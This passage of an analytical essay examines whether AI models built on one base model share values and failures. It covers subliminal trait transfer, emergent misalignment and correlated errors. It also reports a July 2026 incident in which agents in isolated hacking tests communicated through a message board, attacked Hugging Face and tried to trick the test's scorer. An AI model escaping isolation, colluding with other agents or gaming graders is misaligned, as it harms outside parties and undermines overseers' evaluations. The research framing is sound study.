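Δ · Δ_student = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

The overlap is a square and cannot be negative, so a small step never moves the student away from the teacher, and moves it closer unless the trait has no effect on the output for x. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the overlap is no longer a square and can be positive or negative.

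*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) reproduced the effect in a small network. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits through ten of its outputs, while three spare outputs had no task. The student trained only on random noise, learning to match the teacher's three spare outputs. It then recognised 54 per cent of real digits, compared with 10 per cent by chance.

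The transfer failed when the teacher's weights had moved too far from the shared starting point. Raising the teacher's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01 reduced the student's accuracy from 50 per cent to chance, although the teacher still recognised about 95 per cent of digits. Two heavily post-trained siblings might likewise be too far apart for traits to pass between them, but the digit network is much too small to show what distance would prevent transfer between language models.

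*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes earlier work that found that traits pass from a teacher model to a student mainly through rare "divergence tokens", the words or numbers where teachers with different traits would write different things. Hiding those tokens from the student mostly removed the transfer. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often acquire traits related to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own trait.

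In subliminal learning, the teacher and student have closely related weights, so a similar change has a similar effect in both. This does not show that siblings have the same values. If the teacher and student had the same preferences to begin with, there would be nothing to transfer. It is also unclear whether the student acquires a value at all. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that when the teacher loves owls, the student may have learned to like owls, or its concept of an owl may just be more active.

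The practical danger is that siblings could become more alike without anyone noticing. If the law firm's developer trains its assistant on routine documents written by the publicity agency's assistant, it might pick up some of that assistant's loyalty to clients, even if the developer first removes everything that expresses it. Training could then make part of a prompted persona permanent in the law firm's model.

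### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an assistant on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The resulting model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight selected questions and in 6 per cent on a broader set of 48. When the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

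Different kinds of bad training seem to produce this behaviour through similar internal changes. Soligo and colleagues (2025) reported that a direction found in one misaligned fine-tune also worked in others. Nadaf compared fine-tunes of a 14-billion-weight Qwen assistant, trained separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. The fine-tunes shared a direction, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 by chance. In a smaller Qwen model, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined attention heads, components that carry information from one word to another. Across three fine-tunes, three of the five heads that contributed most to misalignment were in the same places. This is weaker evidence, because heads in the same place may have different functions.

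Nadaf also tested whether the relevant structure existed before the harmful training. The test ran the original assistant on identical answers twice, once with a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Any difference in the activations therefore came from the description. Across four unrelated topics, the differences lay along largely the same few directions.

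Blocking these directions throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the non-random directions to the original assistant, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned. These results are strong evidence that the harmful training used something already in the model. However, blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training examples, so it did not cleanly separate the broad effect from the narrow one.

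The starting model had already been post-trained, so the structure may come from post-training rather than from the base model. The same limitation applies to the other comparisons of misaligned fine-tunes, which all started from an assistant and so share its post-training.

Unrelated training mistakes can reduce value diversity by changing different fine-tunes in the same way. One developer might accidentally train a law firm's assistant on bad contracts, while another trains a laboratory's assistant on falsified test reports. If both models shift towards the same reckless character, their values will be more alike than their training data would suggest.

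Harmful training may also damage a model's ability to play different characters. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) trained GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code. Insecure code made all four models less aligned, so this vulnerability is not limited to one base model. GPT-4.1's alignment score fell from 93 to 42 out of 100. Each model then played 100 personas and, as each one, answered every question in a questionnaire about moral concerns ten times.

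GPT-4o originally chose the highest or lowest rating in 19 per cent of its answers. After training on insecure code it did so in 73 per cent, and after training on secure code in 48 per cent. The consistency of a persona's repeated answers to the same question also fell, by an average of 75 per cent after insecure code and 60 per cent after secure code. Most of this drop therefore does not depend on the code being insecure. The models lost no detectable accuracy on a general knowledge test.

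Costa and Vicente also examined the activations of one Qwen model as it took on 1,000 personas. After the model was trained on insecure code, its activations differed between personas along fewer directions, particularly in the last layers. Fine-tuning can apparently both select one of the model's original characters and narrow their range. An operator who relies on personas for variety would get less of it from the fine-tune than from the original assistant, and the personas would be less stable.

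### The last stretch of pretraining

If fine-tunes keep so much from earlier training, changing the base slightly might give its fine-tunes different values. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six versions of an early checkpoint of OLMo-2 with 1 billion weights. They trained each version on another 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of a different kind of text, such as ordinary web pages, mathematics or discussions of harmful requests with criticism of unsafe answers. This added about 1 per cent to the checkpoint's pretraining. They then gave all six versions the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization.

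After supervised fine-tuning, the web version and the safety version scored within about a point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability. Preference optimization then lowered the web version's refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points and the safety version's by 24.0, because its examples rewarded helpfulness. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task also lowered the rates, by 16.9 and 6.1 points respectively.

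The order of the material also mattered. Two more versions were trained on the same safety text and filtered web text in opposite orders. Refusal fell by an average of 20.9 points across three tests when the safety text came last, compared with 35.9 when it came first. The advantage also faded as the 500 million tokens became a smaller share of the total. On the full set of test prompts, it was 9.1 points at the early checkpoint and about 0.5 at a checkpoint that had been trained on 4 trillion tokens.

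A fine-tune can inherit a tendency from its base model that no test reveals until someone trains the fine-tune further. Fine-tunes of the same base model share its pretraining, so the same later update might weaken the same safeguard in all of them, although differences in their post-training may also affect whether this happens.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro found no comparable shift in values. In the sycophancy test, the ranking of the versions depended on how they scored the answers, and the tests of personas and values showed no consistent direction. They conclude that the effect is specific to how refusal responds to training. This null result is weak evidence that late pretraining can't change values, because the models were tiny by current standards, the change was small, and a test whose results depend on the scoring method could easily miss a real difference. Marks and colleagues cite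 contrary evidence from Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that adding more descriptions of good AI behaviour to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of bad behaviour made it behave worse.

### Inherited and later traits

The base had a strong influence in the cross-tuning study, yet siblings in the sycophancy study gave way to pressure on different moral questions. These findings seem to conflict partly because the studies made different comparisons. Itzhak and colleagues tested whether models from the same base are more alike than models from different bases. Huang and Cai mostly compared models within one family, after controlling for each model's unpressured answers. Siblings can resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders and still give way on different questions.

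In the cross-tuning results, grouping models by base scored nearly four times as high as grouping them by data when comparing averages for each bias, but only about twice as high when comparing single scenarios. These two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, because one uses 32 numbers per model and the other 6,000. Still, the pattern fits Huang and Cai's finding that a model largely inherits how much it yields from its base, while later training largely determines where it yields.

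The content of the training data probably matters most. The models in the *Value Drifts* study took on the stances in their instruction data, which discussed topics such as immigration directly. Tulu-2 and Flan probably contain few lessons about anchoring or belief bias, and the base had more influence on those biases. A model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics also still yielded on nearly the same moral questions as its base. Post-training may override the base on matters that its examples address and leave much of the rest alone. Emergent misalignment complicates this account, since a few thousand examples of bad code changed answers on unrelated topics, though that training also seems to have used traits that the model could already represent.

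On this reading, a fine-tune most likely inherits from its base model the range of characters it can take on, how strong tendencies such as sycophancy are in general, and the errors that nobody thought to train against. Post-training more likely determines its opinions on topics in the data, the moral theory it endorses and the questions on which it gives way. Putting confidentiality above public safety could also come from post-training, if a developer trains for it deliberately, while uncritical trust in managers seems more likely to be inherited.

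Several of the measurements cannot show where a value comes from. Shared directions and attention heads show what a model can represent, but not which values take priority when they conflict. Experiments that start from a finished assistant cannot separate the effects of its base model from those of its post-training. The cross-tuning study measured errors of judgement, using datasets that were not designed to teach opposing values. A more informative experiment would train two base models separately on each of two datasets, one teaching models to prioritize confidentiality and the other public safety, and then test all four resulting models on conflicts that appear in neither dataset.

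## Do variants of one base model fail together?

The fourth test of genuine diversity is whether the systems' serious failures happen together. Researchers have mostly measured this on questions with known answers, where they can tell a failure from a difference of opinion.

### Coincidence beyond chance

If two models each get 40 per cent of questions wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 16 per cent of questions (0.4 × 0.4) by chance. Any measure of shared failure has to allow for this overlap. On multiple-choice questions, two models choosing the same wrong option suggests a common cause more strongly than their choosing different wrong options.

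Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, took both points into account. They counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer, as a share A of the cases in which at least one of them was wrong. Chance alone would produce

A_chance = h · p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and h is the probability that two wrong answers match. As with Cohen's kappa, the corrected measure is

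κ = (A − A_chance) / (1 − A_chance).

If two models each have an error rate of 0.4 and err independently, both are wrong on 0.16 of all questions and at least one is wrong on 0.64, so both are wrong on 0.25 of the questions that at least one misses. If their wrong answers match half the time, they give the same wrong answer on 0.125 of those questions by chance (A_chance). An observed share of 0.3 then gives a κ of 0.2.

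Tieman and Markou estimated h for each question from all the other models in their study, so when nearly every model tends to choose the same wrong option, agreement on that option counts as chance. This is right for testing whether two models are unusually alike, but it leaves out the danger from mistakes that nearly all models share. The owners of the heaters would be no better off if every other assistant on the market would also have believed the forged note.

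Many studies use a simpler measure. They score each question 1 for an error and 0 for a right answer, then calculate the correlation r between two models' scores. If both models have the error rate p, the probability that the second fails when the first has failed is

p + r(1 − p).

If p is 0.1 and r is 0.5, that probability is 55 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for independent models. In the invented heater example, a shared cause silences all five assistants in 5 per cent of cases, and the example's figures correspond to an r of about 0.47.

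A high r can come from differences in question difficulty rather than from a common origin. If half the questions in a test are easy and half are very hard, all models will tend to fail on the hard half, and so will people.

### How many independent systems a group is worth

The correlation also determines how much a group gains from its size. Suppose that n systems have errors with the same variance σ², and that every pair has the same correlation r. The variance of their average error is

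(1/n²) · [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] = (σ²/n) · [1 + (n − 1)r].

For k independent systems it would be σ²/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the effective number of independent systems:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If r is 0, the group counts as n systems, and if r is 1, it counts as one. As n grows, the result approaches 1/r but never exceeds it, so when r is 0.5, a million systems count as no more than two.

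*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) measured such correlations in 17 vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The models came from eight families, including Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo. On about 20,000 questions, the average correlation was 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between models of different families.

| If every pair had | 17 models would be worth | and any number at most |
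|---|---|---|
| r = 0.67 (same family) | 1.45 | 1.49 |
| r = 0.53 (different families) | 1.79 | 1.89 |

Replacing 17 relatives with 17 strangers would thus add only about a third of an independent system.

Bugaud's own figure for the 17 models is higher, at 2.86, because it comes from a different method. It uses the eigenvalues λ of the table of correlations, which show how much of the variation in errors lies along each independent direction, and calculates

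(Σλ)² / Σλ².

When all correlations are equal, this equals n / (1 + (n − 1)r²), the earlier formula with r squared. The result is larger than the earlier formula gives because r is below 1. Bugaud's figure measures how many separate patterns the errors follow, while the earlier formula measures how much averaging reduces the errors.

Combining the models brought little practical gain. A vote weighted towards the more accurate models scored 86.7 per cent, only 0.4 points above the best single model. On a second set of questions, the vote did slightly worse than the best model. On 2.5 per cent of the main set, the best model was right but the majority was wrong. Giving each family a single vote recovered about a quarter of the accuracy on those questions, but lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on a much larger group of easy ones, because weak families then counted as much as larger, stronger ones.

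These numbers are only a rough guide to variants of one base language model. The models answered questions about images, and the correlations include the effect of shared difficulty. A family can also contain models with different bases. The five Qwen2.5-VL models include three fine-tunes with 7 billion weights, but also models with 32 and 72 billion, which must have separate bases. Variants of one base may well have a correlation above 0.67.

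The formula also describes errors that can average out. Whether all five heater assistants stay silent depends on how their failures cluster, which pairwise correlations do not determine. The same r could come from one cause that silences all five or from several causes that each silence two or three.

### Do separate base models do better?

Bugaud's results suggest that separate base models fail together somewhat less often than related models do, but far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern for jailbreaks, where models from a single pretraining run were the most alike.

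*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) covered more than 350 models. Tieman and Markou cite it as evidence that models from different leading laboratories choose the same wrong answers more often than their individual error patterns predict. A buyer who uses assistants from three companies should therefore not count them as three independent judges.

Tieman and Markou tried to find out which pairs of models are more independent. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, then compared the answers with a file compressor, which shortens a text by exploiting its regularities. If two texts shrink much further together than separately, they share regularities. With C for the compressed length and xy for the two texts joined together, the distance between x and y is

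[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)).

Two texts that compress to 1,000 bytes each and to 1,600 together have a distance of 0.6. Part of that distance reflects how often each character occurs, so the researchers repeated the calculation with the bytes of each answer shuffled and removed what they could predict from the shuffled versions. The remainder reflects how a model orders its text.

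They then gave the same models ten unrelated benchmarks, five times each. Pairs whose open-ended answers were further apart on this measure shared fewer failures. The rank correlation was −0.216 (95 per cent interval −0.309 to −0.122) after controlling for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, though on six the interval included zero. The average κ was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different, so even the most different pairs agreed on wrong answers more than chance predicts.

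Differences in meaning between two models' answers did little to predict whether the models would make the same mistakes. The average κ was 0.141 for the pairs whose answers were closest in meaning and 0.139 for those furthest apart. Two assistants can apparently say quite different things in ordinary conversation and still make the same mistakes, which gives reason to doubt that varied personas prevent shared errors. But the experiment compared different models without persona prompts, and the association was weak. Nobody has yet shown that choosing models by this distance makes a group more reliable.

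Forecasting is a more extreme case. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the formula above, the three are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. All three also tended to overestimate the probabilities.

Some of that correlation comes from how Spiro defined an error, as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome scored 1 or 0. Three models that answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, however they reached those answers. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, which suggests that the models' errors are more correlated than people's, if the earlier work calculated errors the same way. The models are also old. Some had probably seen the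 outcomes in their training text, but leaving out the suspect questions made almost no difference.

### The same answer to an open question

Separate models also resemble each other on open-ended requests, where no answer is wrong. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to some 26,000 such requests and found that different models often gave very similar answers. It measured similarity by turning each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculating how close the lists were.

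Schaeffer and colleagues later criticised the threshold for counting two answers as similar. According to Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, they found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs of genuinely different answers passed it. Some of the reported sameness was therefore an artefact of the threshold, though part of the effect remained under their stricter comparison.

Parikh avoided the problem by asking for one word and counting only exact matches. He put 96 requests such as "Name a tree" to 105 models, usually eight times each. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the answers for trees. When the request was just to pick a word, 46 per cent of the answers were "serendipity". The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data. When models did not give the most common answer, they mostly gave the same second one. For example, "mustard"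 made up 91 per cent of the condiments other than ketchup.

Models of the same family shared particular rare answers more often than their general answer tendencies would predict, although no single pair of related models stood out. But models from different companies also agreed on "oak", and some of this agreement seems to arise after pretraining. In three openly published training pipelines, supervised fine-tuning shifted models towards the common answers more than any other step. A developer who used several base models but trained them all on similar sample answers might therefore lose some of the variety that the separate bases provided.

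The models that gave the most unusual answers had mostly been lightly post-trained or trained for personas. Much of their originality disappeared when Parikh made them always choose the most probable next word. They differed from other models more in how widely they sampled than in their most probable words.

These experiments show that many models have the same default answer. This is harmless when the answer is "oak", but if the default were wrong, most of the models would be wrong together.

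### From factual errors to values

There is much less evidence on values. In the most relevant study, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will. Each dilemma had two medically reasonable recommendations. Twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered every case ten times, and 25 US physicians answered each case once.

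The researchers inferred a value profile from these choices. Annotators had marked whether each recommendation promoted (+1), violated (−1) or did not affect (0) four principles, namely respect for the patient's wishes, benefit to the patient, avoidance of harm, and justice. If Δ_v is the difference between the two recommendations on principle v, the model for the probability p of choosing the first is

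ln[p / (1 − p)] = Σ_v w_v Δ_v.

A large weight w_v means that someone tends to favour that principle even at the expense of others. The researchers converted the four weights into shares that add up to one, then compared profiles with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two profiles P and Q with the average M, it is

½ Σ_v P_v log(P_v / M_v) + ½ Σ_v Q_v log(Q_v / M_v),

which is zero for identical profiles and grows as they move apart.

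| Group | Mean divergence between members | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 models | 0.100 | 0.058 to 0.146 |
| 25 physicians | 0.114 | 0.086 to 0.142 |

On this evidence, the models' priorities were about as varied as the physicians', but the interval for the difference is wide enough that the models could be less than half as varied or about a third more varied. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave the patient's wishes between 6 and 13 per cent of the total weight, compared with 44 per cent for the physicians as a group, so a patient would hear very different advice from them. The exact rankings are less certain, because when other physicians marked the cases again, the full order of the four principles stayed the same for only two of the twelve models.

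The models differed from one another, but each was mostly consistent across its own runs. In 82 per cent of cases, the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten, whereas physicians were about as divided on the typical case as a group split 18 to 7. Rewording the cases changed few decisions. Each model behaved like one physician with firm opinions, and Chandak and colleagues point out that a patient usually uses only one model. The study did not compare fine-tunes of a single base, so it cannot show whether they would vary as much as the models it tested.

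*Stress-Testing Model Specs* reported that models from one company tend to share priorities, and this was clear in many of its 26 categories of values. The Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, while OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency and professional excellence. But models from the same company also disagreed on many of the study's requests. More than 20,000 requests strongly divided the five Claude models, and more than 26,000 strongly divided the five OpenAI models.

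That study also contains a rare measurement of how often a whole group of models fails together when values conflict. Three judge models checked the answers of the five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. They faulted all five answers on 1.1 per cent of a random sample of requests, and on 5.1 per cent of the requests where the five models disagreed most. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* attributes many of these cases to contradictions in the specification, which leave no answer that satisfies every rule. The judges counted doubtful answers as faults and often disagreed with each other, so the percentages are approximate. Still, failures by all five models were more common where the models disagreed most, and the common cause was apparently the specification rather than a base model.

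### What errors do not tell us about values

Putting Bugaud's 0.67 into the formula would not show that siblings share two thirds of their values. Agreement on a wrong answer to a factual question is a failure, but both recommendations in a clinical dilemma are defensible, so twelve models that agreed on one of them might all be right or might all have the same prejudice.

Shared factual errors and shared value priorities also have different causes. Models miss the same factual questions partly because those questions are hard or the relevant text is scarce, and better models will answer some of them. But greater ability does not by itself change whether an assistant puts confidentiality above public safety. The cross-tuning and constitution experiments suggest that post-training also affects factual errors and value priorities differently.

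The correlation of everyday errors across variants is also a poor guide to whether the variants will share serious failures of value. Everyday errors are common enough to count, but serious failures are rare and often depend on unusual circumstances.

The evidence on errors does apply directly when the failure is an error of judgement, as when the heater assistants treated the forged note as genuine. Sibling models may be as likely to share such an error as the vision-language models were to misread the same pictures.

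### Copies in use

Unmodified copies are the clearest case of variants failing together. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, lists correlation as one way its model differs from a human professional, because the copies' choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound. The document gives no measurements, but the repeated runs in the clinical study are consistent with this claim.

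In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. Many found a way to communicate through a message board, and some went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of those joined the attack. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved were instances of one internal model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

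The 58 per cent figure is not the chance that any given copy would join an attack, because the 1,200 were a small and unusual part of all the agents in the test. Most had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and had looked for ways to cheat. Their decisions were also not independent, because the agents read each other's messages and assigned each other work. At the height of the attack, more than 90 per cent of the agents active on the board were taking part. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that their most common reason for taking part was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

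The attack therefore spread from agent to agent, and their shared weights may have helped. Wijk and colleagues often saw agents understand messages that seemed too brief to make sense on their own. They suggest that the agents had an implicit shared context because they were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

A population with other models in it might have slowed the spread. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 10 per cent of the records investigators collected from users of the board, but only about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. Its instances may have joined less readily than those of the internal model, although both figures are rough and the two models may have had different tasks or arrived at different times. OpenAI withheld details of how it trained the internal model, so it is unclear from the report whether the two models share a base.

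About 500 agents on the board did not join, but most of them don't count as objectors, because many were active at other times or busy cheating in other ways. At least one agent concluded that another agent's activity was malicious and refused to take part, but the attack went ahead without it.

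## If the best values can be copied, why keep others?

Copies of a model share its successes as well as its failures. If one assistant reliably objects when it finds the file on the leaking valve, its copies will too, so a developer who has such an assistant may see no reason to run any other. The argument for this view, the duplication argument, has five premises.

1. One value profile is better than all the others.
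2. Developers can find out which one it is.
3. The profile that is best for one system is best for every system.
4. It will stay the best.
5. Copying a system that has it costs very little.

It follows that every system with a different profile does less good than a copy of the best system would do in its place.

Let u(v) be the good that a system with value profile v does, and v* the best profile. The loss in a population of n systems is then

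loss = Σ_i [u(v*) − u(v_i)],

where v_i is the profile of system i. The loss is zero only if every system's profile is as good as v*. This formula uses the same u for every system and adds up the good that each one does separately. So the third premise contains two claims: that the best profile doesn't depend on a system's job, and that it doesn't depend on which other systems work alongside it.

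### Why copying strengthens the argument

The argument has little force for living things because nobody could act on it. A farmer can't replace a herd with copies of the best cow. The cow's calves get only half their genes from her, and even a clone might turn out differently, as the mollies did. A city with one outstanding judge still needs its other judges, because she can hear only so many cases. But a developer can make a million exact copies of a finished model.

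Writers on brain emulation saw this possibility early. An emulation, or em, would be a computer model of a person's brain, accurate enough to behave as that person would. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines training an em for a job and copying it a million times. He told Gizmodo that the original could be the human best suited to the work. According to a passage on Econlib, even the most skilled ems could then be as plentiful as any others, so employers who now hire few lawyers because lawyers are expensive would hire more.

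Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, applied the same idea to motives. An organisation could save an em and test copies of it in staged situations until it was sure of their loyalties. It could then run as many copies as it needed, deleting each one after a short period of work and starting a fresh copy from the saved state, before experience could change their values. Billions of copies could staff "an ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force". Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related ems whose members will sacrifice themselves for its aims. He expected competition to favour such groups, partly because they could accept losses that no ordinary society would risk. If a war destroyed nine tenths of the copies, the rest could replace them as soon as they had the hardware. *Evolutionary pressures on the values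 of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman 2010), a seminar, extended the argument to intelligent software in general.

Today's assistants already work somewhat like this, since every new conversation starts from the same weights. But Shulman was predicting which groups would win, and he did not assume their values would be good. He thought the same copies could enforce a liberal constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

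### Who decides which profile is best?

The first premise may be false, because some conflicts between goods may have several equally good resolutions, as the clinical dilemmas that divided the physicians suggest. But this only slightly weakens the duplication argument, because if three profiles are equally good, a developer loses nothing by copying any one of them.

Uncertainty about which profile is best is a bigger problem, but it doesn't automatically favour diversity either. Suppose a developer thinks three profiles have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of being the right one, and the good done is proportional to the share of systems that have it. Copying the most likely profile into every system gives an expected value of 0.5. Dividing the systems in proportion to the probabilities gives 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, so the developer should copy the most likely profile.

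The answer changes if a few systems that are right can achieve most of the good, as when a single objection would expose the valve. If the good done grows with the square root of the share of systems that are right, the divided population has an expected value of about 0.61, compared with 0.5 for the uniform one. People who are equally uncertain can therefore disagree about diversity because they disagree about how much a minority of good systems can accomplish.

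Another danger is that the candidates will be judged by their own standards. If someone asks which of the five handled the heater files best, the law firm's assistant will probably choose one that protected the client, while the laboratory's assistant will probably choose one that protected the public. Each profile may rate itself highest, and then the result depends only on which one is the judge. Developers already use models to compare answers in preference training, so a model could influence the choice of its own successors. A panel of judges with different profiles would at least reveal the disagreement, but the developer would have to keep several profiles to form that panel.

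The people who choose whom to copy may also want something other than good values. A 2016 Econlib review of Hanson's book suggests that employers who copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humans would pick the most "robot-like" ones. An employer may well prefer a docile worker to a conscientious one. Shulman's tests have a similar weakness because they measure loyalty, and an em can be loyal to a bad government.

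In one of Shulman's own examples, two sets of values remain in use for this reason. Two states distrust each other, and each is run by copies of a different em. To enforce a treaty on dangerous technology, they send out joint inspection teams with members from both lineages. Every member can raise the alarm independently, so neither state has to accept the other's view of which em is best.

### One profile for every job

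Hanson did not expect a single em to do everything. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he thought a few hundred people, perhaps a thousand, would supply all the variation in values and productivity that the em economy needed. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman on the blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that the em with the best average across all tasks may be much worse at each task than the best em for that task.

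In an invented example, a generalist scores 8 in each of three jobs, while three specialists each score 10 in a different job and 5 in the other two. The generalist has the best average and would be chosen if only one em could be copied. But three copies of it would score 24 in total, while the three specialists, each doing their best job, would score 30. Easy copying doesn't favour the generalist, because the specialists are easy to copy too.

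Hanson's point is mainly about skill and may not apply to values. A decent person can keep secrets as a defence lawyer and report defects as a safety inspector without changing values. A developer could therefore copy one good set of values into every system and let each system's instructions describe its role. This is a good answer when a role only requires different conduct, but it is less convincing when the role requires a system to resist instructions. An inspector is useful because a manager can't talk it out of its findings, and a system that adopts whatever role it is given may also adopt one described in a forged note.

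Hanson also doubts that sharing values widely is worth the effort. He says the parts of one brain share values closely, members of a team less so, and citizens of a nation still less. If copies adapt to different jobs, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and correcting these changes could take a lot of effort. Shulman's method of constantly restarting from one saved state avoids the problem, but Hanson replies that it also reduces innovation, since there may be no easy way to merge what separate copies have learned. He adds that people with different values already cooperate through property rights, contracts and trade. He accepts that all the workers in one range of tasks would probably be copies of the same trained em, so workers would be alike within an occupation but differ between occupations.

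His worry about drift applies only weakly to current copies, but it would become more serious if assistants' weights changed as they worked.

Ecology suggests another reason why one profile might not be best for every system. Plankton compete fiercely in sea water that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced all the others. One explanation is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's advantage shrinks as it becomes more common because other species gain more by specialising against it. Suppose a type with a share s of the population has a fitness of 1.2 − 0.4s, while its rival's fitness is always 1. When rare, the type spreads until s = 0.5, where the two are equally fit and coexist.

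The same could happen to AI systems. A fraudster who learns which reassurance stops the most common assistant from objecting can use it wherever that assistant is used, but has little reason to study a rare one. The best profile would then become worse as developers copied it. On the other hand, copies of one mind could trust each other in ways that competing species can't, and this might outweigh the danger. Selection also preserves whatever spreads, good or bad, and the same mechanism can maintain a minority of cheats in a mostly honest population. The argument from niches is therefore a reason to expect several value profiles to survive where AI systems compete, but only a weak reason to want them.

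### When circumstances change

The best values may depend on conditions that don't last. For example, Anthropic wants Claude to be cautious about drastic action partly because Claude can check so little. If assistants could one day confirm the facts with a trusted official, it might be better for them to report wrongdoing more readily.

Defenders of duplication have a strong reply to the claim that a value monoculture loses its alternatives forever. Weights don't decay, so a developer can store a model and run it again years later, much as Shulman's ems start work from saved states. Storing a model costs far less than running it for thousands of customers, and a stored model can't harm anyone.

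But an archive contains only the profiles that someone has already made, and an old model has no information about events since its training. Someone also has to notice that the current profile no longer works well. If all the assistants and the models that evaluate them share that profile, they will tend to rate its results favorably. The people in charge may not want to change it either. Restarting every copy from the same saved state prevents its values from improving as well as from getting worse.

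### A team of the best problem solvers

The duplication argument also assumes that a population does best when every member is a copy of the best individual. A theorem in the study of groups describes conditions under which this is false.

Imagine a team looking for the most efficient design for an engine. Each member improves the design until it gets stuck, and then the next member continues from there. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, write V(x) for the quality of a solution x and φ(x) for the solution where a searcher φ stops after starting from x. There is one best solution, x*, and a searcher never ends up with a worse solution than it started with. The theorem has three further conditions:

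- Each searcher fails to reach x* from at least one starting point.
- For every solution other than x*, at least one searcher would not get stuck there.
- One searcher has a better average result than all the others.

Someone then draws a team at random from a pool in which the same kind of searcher can come up any number of times. If the rarest kind has a probability m of being drawn, the chance that all n members get stuck at a particular wrong solution is at most

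(1 − m)^n,

which approaches zero as the team grows. A large enough random team therefore finds x*. To assemble the rival team, someone makes a much larger draw and keeps only the best individuals. If the draw is large enough, they are all copies of the single best searcher, so they get stuck wherever it does and do no better than one copy alone. Hong and Page explain that the members are identical only because this version of the proof assumes a finite number of solutions. In the general version they are merely similar.

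They also ran a simulation in which 2,000 points on a circle each had a random value between 0 and 100. Each searcher had a list of three step lengths, such as (1, 4, 11), and moved forward by one of those steps whenever this led to a higher value. The random team's average result over 50 trials was better each time.

| Team size | Longest step allowed | Best individuals | Random team |
|---|---|---|---|
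| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The searchers hardly differed in ability, so choosing at random sacrificed little ability. In one typical run, the best searcher averaged 87.3 on its own and the worst averaged 84.3.

### Diversity or randomness?

*Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), by the mathematician Abigail Thompson, argues that the theorem is wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. The correction adds the condition that no two solutions have the same value. The theorem's assumptions then already imply that all the searchers together always find the best solution and that copies of one searcher do not always find it, so the mixed team's win is unsurprising.

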